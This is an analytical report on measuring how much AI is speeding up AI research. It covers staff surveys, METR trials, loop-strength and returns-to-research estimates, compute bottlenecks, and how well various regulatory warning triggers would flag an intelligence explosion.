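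Speed tends to exceed value because people take on extra work that AI makes faster. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and ten hours using AI to build charts that would have taken 90 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 120 hours instead of 40, so her speed has tripled. But she would never have spent 90 hours on charts. If the charts are worth the same as 20 hours of her ordinary work, she produces 50 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, 1.25 times as much as she would without AI. METR considers value the closer guide to someone's contribution to AI research, although people find value harder to judge than speed.

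The more serious problem is bias. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. People also misjudge their own gains, as METR found in a trial in early 2025. In that trial, as Tadepalli describes it, 16 experienced developers worked on issues from their own software projects, and METR decided by coin flip whether they could use AI on each one. On average, they overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know this result well, reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the 2026 survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two questions. It found public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

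Anthropic's polls produce higher numbers. In a Slack poll for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's document on the model's abilities and risks, about 130 employees reported a gain of roughly 4x. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of how long their current tasks would take without AI, the question that gave 3x in the chart example. The 12x figure from October probably has the same problem. The Indian Express reports that 12x was double what staff had claimed a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

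A controlled trial would remove much of this bias, but trials are getting harder to run. In February, METR (2026) described problems with which people and tasks ended up in its newer developer study. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more developers now decline to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so the trial underestimates the speedup. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. This kind of trial works worst when the multiple is high, which is when a warning is most needed.

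The remaining option is to measure the pace of progress directly from benchmark scores. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Mowshowitz lists later figures of at least 1.5x from the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7x from a card for a Haiku model, and 1.9x from METR's November assessment. None of them establishes a sustained doubling, since even METR's 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x includes values below and above 2x.

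The benchmark figure is also out of date by the time anyone reads it, because METR's estimate averages about a year of progress and the assessment took another 11 weeks. An average of 1.9x could mean that the pace jumped to 1.9x at the start of that year and stayed there, or that it rose steadily from 1x to 2.8x. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. The statistical interval therefore leaves out some of the uncertainty.

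The figures conflict less when they are on the same scale. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which the stock of chips is fixed and a labour uplift of 4x raises the pace of research to 1.6x.

| Reading in 2026 | What people measured | Reported multiple | Rough equivalent as a pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, February to April | value of a person's work | 1.4–2x | 1.1–1.3x |
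| Mythos Preview poll, April | staff's own productivity | 4x | 1.6x |
| METR's poll at Anthropic, October | staff's own productivity | 12x | 2.3x |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | pace of progress | at least 1.5x | at least 1.5x |
| METR's assessment, November | pace of progress | 1.9x | 1.9x |

A worker who reports 4x and a company that reports at least 1.5x could both be right. The match is only approximate, because the system cards and METR's assessment count progress from all sources and the groups differ. There is no reason to expect an academic using a public model to gain as much as an Anthropic engineer using an unreleased one.

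### Why growth is harder to measure than the level

If two readings have independent errors of equal size, then

**error in growth rate = √2 × error in one reading / years between readings**

Suppose each reading of the multiple has an error of 0.3 in logarithms, or about 30%. Two readings six months apart then give a growth rate with an error of 1.41 × 0.3 / 0.5, or about 0.85 a year. A multiple that doubles every year grows at 0.69 a year, so the error is larger than the growth an official would be looking for.

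For example, a laboratory's speedup might hold steady at 2x while its first reading is 1.5x and its second is 2.7x. An official would see growth of about 1.2 a year, which would more than triple the speedup annually. Errors that large would be fairly bad luck, but smaller ones are enough to cause a false alarm. With an error of 0.85, a laboratory whose speedup isn't growing has about a one in five chance of appearing to more than double it each year.

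More frequent readings greatly reduce the error. If evaluators take 13 monthly readings and fit a straight line to their logarithms, the error falls to about 0.27 a year, and the chance of the same false alarm falls to about one in 200. This takes a year, though evaluators could issue less certain estimates sooner.

This calculation assumes that each month's error is independent of the last, which probably isn't true of surveys. Exaggeration by a constant factor still doesn't affect measured growth, but if staff gradually exaggerate more, the increase will look like growth in the multiple. If they overstate the multiple by a factor of 2 in January and 2.5 in December, they add 0.22 a year to its apparent growth, however many surveys the company runs in between.

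The same 30% error matters most at low multiples if the rule is based on the excess over 1x. A reading of 1.5x could mean an excess anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0, and a reading of 3x could mean an excess from 1.2 to 3.0.

Benchmark scores don't avoid the problem. The pace is already a difference between two scores, so a change in pace requires a difference between differences. Suppose a laboratory gains 20 points a year and each score has an error of one point. The pace over six months then has an error of 2.8 points a year, or 14%. The change in pace from one half-year to the next has an error of 4.9 points a year, about a quarter of the pace itself. (It is worse than two independent errors would suggest, because the score in the middle counts in both halves. If that score is too high, the first half looks too fast and the second too slow.)

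Evaluators could instead measure growth over longer periods. METR's interval for Anthropic implies an error of about 0.16 in log terms. Two assessments that precise, a year apart, would give the growth of the pace to within about 0.22 a year. But if the excess speedup doubles every five months, it would double more than twice in that year.

The most consistent series so far comes from METR's survey, which used the same wording to ask about three dates. Respondents recalled a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. On these figures, the excess over 1x doubled about every seven months in the first year and would take about 20 months to double again. Respondents seem to expect slower growth, though they gave the 2025 figure from memory and the 2027 figure is a guess. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would let it compare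 their predictions with what they report later.

Anthropic's automation index is available much sooner. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that in September the company published a figure for August, along with other measures such as the number of AI agents then doing its research and engineering, roughly 30,000. A monthly release would be frequent enough for a growth alarm, but evaluators would still have to convert the share of work that AI leads into a speedup.

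### Rebuilding the estimate of loop strength

Loop strength requires more kinds of data than the other two measures. The earlier figure of 0.56 comes from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which sets returns to research at one because inputs have grown about as fast as software efficiency. Each year, headcount at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, while efficiency has tripled.

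The other fixed value, 6.5 ECI points per logarithmic unit of software efficiency, comes from how scores rise with training compute across the models in Epoch AI's data. Together they give

**L = 1 × 6.5 × (logarithmic gain in research effort per ECI point)**

Loop strength reaches one when the last term is 1/6.5, or 0.154, hence the threshold of 15% per point.

Spreading the 4x from the Mythos Preview poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 9% per point, or 0.087 in logarithms, so L is 0.56. (Dividing the rounded 9% by the rounded 15% gives 0.6.) The calculation assumes no gain before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers.

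The result is well below one, but it varies a good deal with the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and on how much of the development process each study covers. The table shows how the result changes when one input is varied at a time.

| Change to the calibration | Loop strength |
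|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff gained 2x, not 4x | 0.28 |
| Staff gained 4x, but labour makes up half of research effort | 0.28 |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |

The highest published figure for efficiency growth is enough on its own to put the loop above one. The two changes to the staff figure lower the loop's value and seem more likely to be right, because the 4x is self-reported and describes people's work, not the whole research effort. The calibration also pairs one model's productivity gain with another model's capability score. If Mythos Preview scored 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of 16, L would fall to 0.45.

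Another difficulty is that AI itself is now a research input. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that rate, total research inputs would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If efficiency still tripled each year, measured returns would fall from 1 to about 0.73. The fall could be temporary, because the company counts the compute immediately but the resulting discoveries come later.

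An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Staff at Anthropic claimed speedups of about 6x with Mythos 5 and 12x with the newest internal model. If these claims described research effort accurately, which is doubtful, the doubling would put the loop above one if the newer model was less than 4.5 points better. Outsiders would need the scores of unreleased models to check this. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

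The inputs are also fairly old. The estimate that efficiency has tripled is based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, and estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain. There is almost no public data on what laboratories spend to run AI researchers. The estimate of 0.56 is best read as a rough average for the period since coding agents appeared, and an agency could not yet update it each quarter.

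### Published estimates of returns to research

Returns to research have received more attention than loop strength. Tadepalli compares his estimate with several earlier ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden for computer vision, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho for computer chess, and by Ho and Whitfill for language models and computer vision.

| Study | Field or method | Central estimate of r | Range |
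|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | efficiency growth over staff growth | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | efficiency growth over input growth, several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
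| Cunningham and colleagues | AI laboratories | about 1 | none given |

Most of the ranges for r include values both above and below 1. Only Ho and Whitfill's interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is barely above 1. If an alarm required statistically clear evidence that r had crossed 1, there would be little evidence for triggering it.

Tadepalli's 1.07 is efficiency growth of 0.92 a year divided by staff growth of 0.86, both in logarithms. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four figures. Half the weight goes to the fall in the cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, excluding the effect of better hardware (1.17). The other half is split equally among the fall in compute needed to train language models (0.99), the fall in compute needed for image recognition (0.92), and a study that counts only improvements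 that work equally well at any scale (0.09).

Used separately, these figures would give r values of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The last is low because its source attributes almost all past gains to methods whose benefit depends on growing computing power. If that is right, software might improve very little on a fixed stock of chips. Counting experimental compute as a research input raises input growth, the denominator of r, to about 1.15 a year and lowers r to 0.8.

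Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Efficiency returns exceeded one in 56% of the draws and capability returns in 85%. Both exceeded one in 49%, the share he counts as a self-sustaining acceleration. He cautions that this is not the probability of such an acceleration, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency growth. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

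Capability returns look safer, with a central estimate of 3.45, but their interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli estimates them from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. To convert a longer horizon into a larger share of research automated, he uses the spread of human completion times across METR's tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This conversion depends on the tasks that took people more than four hours, and he has only 15 of them. These tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much of real research.

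### The present loop and its long-run limit

Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop's strength is well below one, while Tadepalli finds roughly even odds that the loop is strong enough. These results are compatible because they describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues study how much improvements in software raise research effort now, when people still do much of the work, while Tadepalli considers the limit as technology keeps improving and AI does nearly everything.

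His model can produce both answers for the same laboratory. Suppose the laboratory has 80 human researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of another 20. Doubling AI's efficiency raises total capacity from 100 to 120, which is about a quarter of a doubling. With returns of 1.07, loop strength is about 0.28. Now suppose AI does the work of 2,000 people and can perform nearly all research tasks. Doubling its efficiency raises capacity from 2,080 to 4,080, or 0.97 of a doubling. With the same returns, loop strength is about 1.04, because AI now supplies most of the research.

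An official could therefore believe that the loop is near 0.56 today and still think it about as likely as not to exceed one eventually. The two estimates also go out of date at different rates. If returns to research change slowly, an estimate from year-old data may still be useful. But AI's contribution to research can change with every new model, so a year-old estimate of it is nearly worthless.

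(Tadepalli's long-run figures would be too high if chips for experiments, which his model leaves out, turned out to be the main bottleneck.)

### Data that would narrow the estimates

Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to provide data including spending records, the share of technical advances that AI produced, and the training compute of models released since 2024, ideally with efficiency measured at several scales. Those efficiency measurements would help settle whether software gains depend on more compute, the question behind the 0.09 in Tadepalli's average.

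Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, and several of them would supply these inputs.

| Data | Estimate that would improve | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | returns to research | may require new tests or training runs |
| Number of researchers, and compute spending as a share of research spending | returns to research | commercially sensitive |
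| Compute by use, including running AI researchers | loop strength | companies need a way to classify it |
| Researchers' time by activity, from tracking software | level and growth | privacy |
| Regular staff surveys in fixed words | level and growth | people misjudge their own gains |

Surveys could be improved cheaply. METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge gains more accurately than individual researchers do. It also suggests testing how much people value AI by taking it away from some of them for a month. In METR's own survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it, but METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the benefit.

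The most useful experiment on the wish list for measuring loop strength is a randomised trial of extra capability, in which some staff get a newer model and others keep the old one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so developers would have less reason to refuse. But if completion times typically vary by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, the trial would need about 2,700 tasks in each group to distinguish a 15% gain from a 9% gain. METR's trial in early 2025 had 246 tasks in total. Comparing models five ECI points apart would reduce the requirement to about 110 tasks per group, because the effect would be five times as large. The trial would still measure only the speed gain on particular tasks, which evaluators would have to convert into research effort.

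Companies will resist publishing some of this. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish defends Anthropic's redactions by saying that details of what is driving the speedup could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, such as how compute is distributed, and publish only industry totals. Those totals would be enough to follow the industry's progress, but an alarm for a single company would need that company's own figures.

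Sources also disagree somewhat about how timely these metrics would be. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls them "lagging proxies", whereas Chan and colleagues treat AI's scores on research tasks as a leading indicator.

Both descriptions can be right, because a model's scores come before staff rely on it but after the company has trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI already report several such measures, including OpenAI's figures for how quickly its researchers run experiments. As *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out, neither company has proposed a value at which any of these measures would trigger limits.

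## Whether a crossing foretells continued acceleration

If evaluators overcame the measurement problems and found that a laboratory's loop strength had just passed one, they would know that research could speed up without new staff or chips, but not for how long. Loop strength depends partly on how strongly software improvements raise research effort, and that effect can weaken as research speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as local, meaning that it may hold today but not a year from now. A fast-rising multiple is no more reliable a sign of continued acceleration, because whatever weakens the loop also slows the multiple's growth.

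### Too few chips for experiments

AI can propose thousands of changes to a training method, but testing them requires chips. Whether more AI labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with another. If it is above one, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by choosing them better or learning more from small ones. If it is below one, the stock of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

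The table shows how research effort grows with labour when the stock of chips is fixed and both inputs matter equally at the start.

| Research labour | Effort at an elasticity of 0.5 | At an elasticity of 1 | At an elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.46x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 1.98x | 10x | 30x |

The three cases are nearly impossible to tell apart after one doubling of labour, but the same reading at the crossing can precede very different outcomes. Suppose AI does all the research labour, returns to research are 2.4, and loop strength starts at 1.2 in each case. Once labour has grown tenfold, loop strength is 1.8 at an elasticity of two, still 1.2 at an elasticity of one, and about 0.2 at an elasticity of 0.5. In the last case, it falls below one after labour has grown by 40%.

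Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the general condition for explosive growth on fixed chips in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If the elasticity is below one, AI that fully replaces human researchers can produce such growth only if proportional improvements get easier to find as software improves. If improvements did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

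To estimate the elasticity, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 firm-years in all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so the firms' purchases give some idea of how readily they substitute between compute and labour. The baseline estimate is 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. An elasticity that high would let AI labour sustain the loop if returns to research were high enough.

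The other version counts experiments close in size to the firm's largest AI models. These experiments have become more expensive even though compute has become cheaper, because the AI models have grown. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

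Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most firms and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction matters only if the true fraction varied, which it may have. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is supposed to study. The baseline result also fell to 0.89, slightly below one, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced compute.

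Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed. (Chan also led the proposal for 14 metrics, with mostly different co-authors.) Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and more research could improve these extrapolations. If AI kept getting better at extrapolating, a laboratory could in effect run more experiments on the same chips.

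### Growth spurts and low ceilings

AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can cause a growth spurt that later stalls. Suppose that training a model to a given ability requires two processes whose computing costs add up, and that AI improves only one of them. If A₁ is the efficiency of the unassisted process and A₂ that of the assisted one, overall efficiency A is given by

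**1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂**

Each term is the compute one process uses. In the table, the assisted process starts at 90 units of compute and the unassisted one stays at 10. The last column compares the overall pace with a normal pace, at which efficiency triples every year.

| Quarter | Gain in the assisted process | Compute for the assisted process | Compute for the unassisted process | Total compute | Overall pace |
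|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 1.5x | 60 | 10 | 70 | 1.3x |
| 2 | 2x | 30 | 10 | 40 | 2.0x |
| 3 | 3x | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2.5x |
| 4 | 5x | 2 | 10 | 12 | 1.9x |
| 5 | 8x | 0.25 | 10 | 10.25 | 0.6x |

AI improves the assisted process by a larger factor every quarter, and the overall pace also rises for the first three quarters. After the second quarter, an official who extrapolated how fast the pace's excess over 1x was growing would expect the pace to reach 10x in about five months. But the pace peaks at 2.5x and falls below normal within nine months, because by then the assisted process uses so little compute that improving it further hardly matters.

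The stall would last only until AI or people made progress on the unassisted process. Researchers would presumably turn to it as soon as it was clearly the bottleneck, so research seems more likely to return to roughly its old pace than to stop completely.

Some processes also have little room to improve. If training code uses half of what a chip can theoretically deliver, further work can at most double its efficiency. AI is likely to help most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. The first kind may not have much room left.

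Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Paying people kept producing gains, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. This is only a hint that AI agents doing research may use up the easy improvements and then get stuck, because the agents' results come from a single run on a model whose training many people had already optimised.

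### Gains that need larger training runs

Software gains may also depend on continued growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and co-authors, who estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, performs much better than its predecessors with a lot of compute but only slightly better with a little.

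Cunningham and colleagues write an extreme version as C = min(A, T) × T. Capability C is training compute T multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute at 10, raising quality from 2 to 10 takes capability from 20 to 100, and raising it further to 50 has no effect. An AI research team with a fixed stock of chips would run into this limit however good its ideas were.

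The laboratory could still use the ideas later, though. If it doubled its compute to 20, capability would jump from 100 to 400, compared with only 200 under the old algorithms. An official who saw progress level off might conclude that the acceleration was over when a shortage of chips had only delayed part of it.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected their compute to keep growing. A laboratory with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

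### When the development cycle stops getting shorter

An acceleration can end while the pace remains very high. Ord expects a software explosion to pass through several phases. Progress starts out exponential, at a rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Eventually the rounds can't get shorter, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Progress then flattens out as it approaches some ceiling.

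Training time is the most obvious limit on how short a round can be, since a large run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues point to two ways around this limit. A laboratory can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the run needed to reach a given ability. They don't know how much either would help.

The growth rate would stop rising at the start of Ord's fast exponential phase, so an alarm based on loop strength might reset then, even though the laboratory would be hardest to oversee during that phase.

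### Narrow gains

The loop could also stay above one while the abilities that worry a government barely change. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. AI might get steadily better at shortening training runs, where success is easy to measure, without getting much better at work whose quality is hard to judge.

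Chan and colleagues explain why this might happen. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present pace. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has instead come from letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this method because agents can test a change and quickly see whether it helped, while a test in biology may need a laboratory and several weeks.

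The choice of measure can make a narrow gain look broad. Ord gives the example of METR's time horizon, which could in principle rise without limit as a model approached perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The model might still be unable to keep learning on the job or do anything original.

This is only partly reassuring, because even a narrow acceleration might be dangerous enough to warrant a warning. Chan and colleagues name cybersecurity and mathematics as fields where AI could become superhuman long before it does so generally. They say this would give society more time to respond, but attacks on computer systems are among the risks that a warning is for. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system could happen to discover something with broad effects, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples.

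### Acceleration financed by revenue

A test that holds computing power fixed can also make the opposite mistake, because it leaves out the economic loops, in which revenue from better AI pays for more chips. One loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe works even without better algorithms. More capable models bring in revenue that pays for larger training runs, and those runs produce more capable models.

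Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine such loops into one condition. They model research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, while higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

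A made-up example with two sectors shows how weak feedback loops can add up. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly progress by 0.7% in software and 0.4% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.5% in software and 0.6% in chips. Growth accelerates only if yearly progress rises by more than 1% for each 1% improvement in the technology, so neither sector can accelerate on its own.

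If software improves by 10% and chips by 8%, yearly progress rises by 11% in software (0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 8) and by 8.8% in chips (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8). In both sectors the rise is 1.1 times the improvement in the technology, so growth accelerates. The 1.1 is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table of effects, which measures how much the whole network amplifies progress. Growth accelerates when it exceeds one. An evaluator who tested software with chips held fixed would have found only 0.7, which is below that threshold.

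In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The singularity is the point at which the model's output becomes infinite, so in practice the model would stop applying some time earlier. Although 5% is a small share, the scenario also assumes full automation of software research, which no laboratory has achieved.

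They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this result if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. That fits the growth-spurt example, where the stall came because AI never began to improve the unassisted process. Whether automation would spread that fast is an open question, and Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

The economic loops probably leave more time to respond than the software loop. New chips require factories, and new data centres require land, power and permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. They also suggest that the economy might grow too slowly to keep funding ever larger investments in AI research. A fixed-compute test can miss real acceleration from the economic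 loops, but that acceleration is relatively easy to see and interrupt.

### How much a temporary acceleration matters

Nobody in this debate expects an acceleration to last forever. Chan and colleagues accept that returns to research must eventually fall below one. The disagreement is about how much progress will come before then, and therefore how seriously to take a crossing.

Those who stress that a crossing is local would treat it as a reason to measure again, because feedback loops change and an early measurement is weak evidence of how far an acceleration will go. Cunningham and colleagues make most of the arguments for this view, but they add that even a local self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

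A spurt can still do a lot before it stalls. In the earlier table, efficiency rises nearly tenfold in 15 months, which would take about 25 months at the normal pace. The size of the spurt depends on how much of the compute the assisted process uses at the start. If it used half, AI could add at most a doubling, or less than eight months of normal progress. If it used 99%, AI could add up to a hundredfold gain, or more than four years of normal progress. A regulator could probably cope with the smaller gain, but the larger one would be hard to oversee even if everyone knew the spurt would end.

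Chan and colleagues favour preparing in advance. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the agreement between the two papers adds little extra evidence. The 22 authors also include Davidson, Eth and Korinek, who wrote some of the other main works in favour of taking an explosion seriously.

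They also estimate how fast progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. They use average figures from three fields of AI research, which put returns to research at about 1.4, and assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If returns stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

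That figure is sensitive to λ, the exponent on research effort in the growth equation, which gets little attention. The averages put λ at 1.40, above its usual maximum of one, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. With λ at 0.5 and the same returns to research, the method gives 44 months instead of 17. Progress would still accelerate, but a government would have more than twice as long to respond.

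Even a λ of 0.5 may be too high when the number of researchers grows enormously. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single company's chips could do the work of at least two million researchers. In standard growth models, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because some research can't be split into tasks that people do at the same time. It still predicts that automated research will produce an explosion, though perhaps a later one.

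### Telling a spurt from a sustained loop

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much compute, data, hard-to-automate tasks and slow processes are holding back progress. An evaluator with access to this information could look for several signs.

| Observation | Suggests a spurt | Suggests a sustained loop |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by processes that AI has not improved | a growing share of the total | a steady or shrinking share |
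| Extra spending on AI researchers | gains soon level off | gains continue |
| Access to chips for experiments | good ideas wait longer for a test | small tests keep predicting large results |
| New algorithms in small training runs | little benefit | similar benefit |
| Tasks without automatic scoring | little improvement | improvement along with the benchmarks |
| Time from one improvement to the next | has stopped shrinking | is still shrinking |

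None of these is conclusive. A laboratory whose rounds of improvement have stopped getting shorter might have entered Ord's fast exponential phase, which would still be a concern. Small training runs could also understate progress if the company plans to buy many more chips.

The share of compute used by unassisted processes may be the most useful sign, because it changes early. In the growth-spurt example, it rises from 10% to 25% in two quarters, when the pace has just reached 2x and is still rising. An evaluator could then calculate that eliminating the assisted process would raise efficiency at most fourfold. For larger gains, AI would have to start improving the unassisted process, so evaluators would need to test new models on that work.

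## How much warning each trigger gives, and rules that combine them

A warning is only useful if it leaves time to act, including time to find out whether the acceleration will last. Three invented laboratories illustrate how much time different triggers would leave. Each reports its research speedup every six months, and the danger mark is arbitrarily set at 10x.

The *steady* laboratory starts at a speedup of 1.2x, and its excess over 1x doubles every year. The *fast* laboratory starts at 1.05x, but its excess doubles every three months. The *levelling* laboratory's speedup rises quickly for a year, as it might after a new tool is introduced, and then flattens out.

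| Research speedup | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.8x |
| Fast | 1.05x | 1.2x | 1.8x | 4.2x | 13.8x |
| Levelling | 1.2x | 1.6x | 2.2x | 2.5x | 2.6x |

A regulator could apply any of these tests to the readings:

- **Level test:** the speedup has reached 2x.
- **Growth test:** the excess has at least doubled at two successive readings.
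- **Loop test:** the speedup has risen by more than 15% (in logarithms) per ECI point since the last reading. This is roughly where the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts loop strength at one.

Applying the loop test requires the simplifying assumptions that every laboratory gains seven ECI points per half-year and that the speedup is a proxy for research effort. The speedup then has to grow about 2.9-fold between readings to trigger the test.

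| Laboratory | Reaches 10x | Level test triggers | Growth test triggers | Loop test triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | month 66 | month 30 | never | never |
| Fast | month 22.5 | month 18 | month 12 | month 24 |
| Levelling | never | month 12 | month 12 | never |

The level test gives three years' notice before the steady laboratory reaches 10x. The growth test misses this laboratory because the excess rises by only 41% between readings. The loop test also misses it, because the speedup can never grow faster than its excess. The acceleration may not be self-sustaining, as the loop test indicates, but a laboratory at 10x would be very hard to oversee either way.

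For the fast laboratory, the growth test gives ten and a half months' notice before the 10x danger mark, when the speedup is only 1.8x. The level test gives four and a half months' notice. The laboratory passes 2x about a month after the month-12 reading, so the test doesn't trigger until the month-18 reading, when the speedup is already 4.2x. The loop test triggers six weeks after the danger mark. The excess over 1x quadruples every six months throughout, but at first it is such a small part of the total that the speedup barely changes.

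Only the loop test avoids a false alarm at the levelling laboratory. At month 12 this laboratory's speedup is 2.2x and the fast one's is 1.8x, so an official who ranked them by level would wrongly worry more about the levelling one.

The loop test's results depend heavily on the two simplifications, though. If λ is 0.5, research effort rises with the square of the speedup, and the test triggers at month 18 for the fast laboratory instead of month 24. The constant ECI pace is a more serious problem, because it is unrealistic at high speedups. A laboratory working at 8x would surely gain more than seven points in six months. If the pace rose in proportion to the speedup, the fast laboratory would gain about 55 points between months 18 and 24, its speedup would rise by only about 2% per point, and the test would never trigger. The test can therefore trigger at month 18, at month 24 or not at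 all on the same path, depending on assumptions that a company could reasonably dispute.

### From 2x to 10x

At 2x the excess is 1, and at 10x it is 9. Getting from one to the other takes log₂ 9, or 3.17, doublings, so

**time from 2x to 10x = 3.17 × doubling time of the excess**

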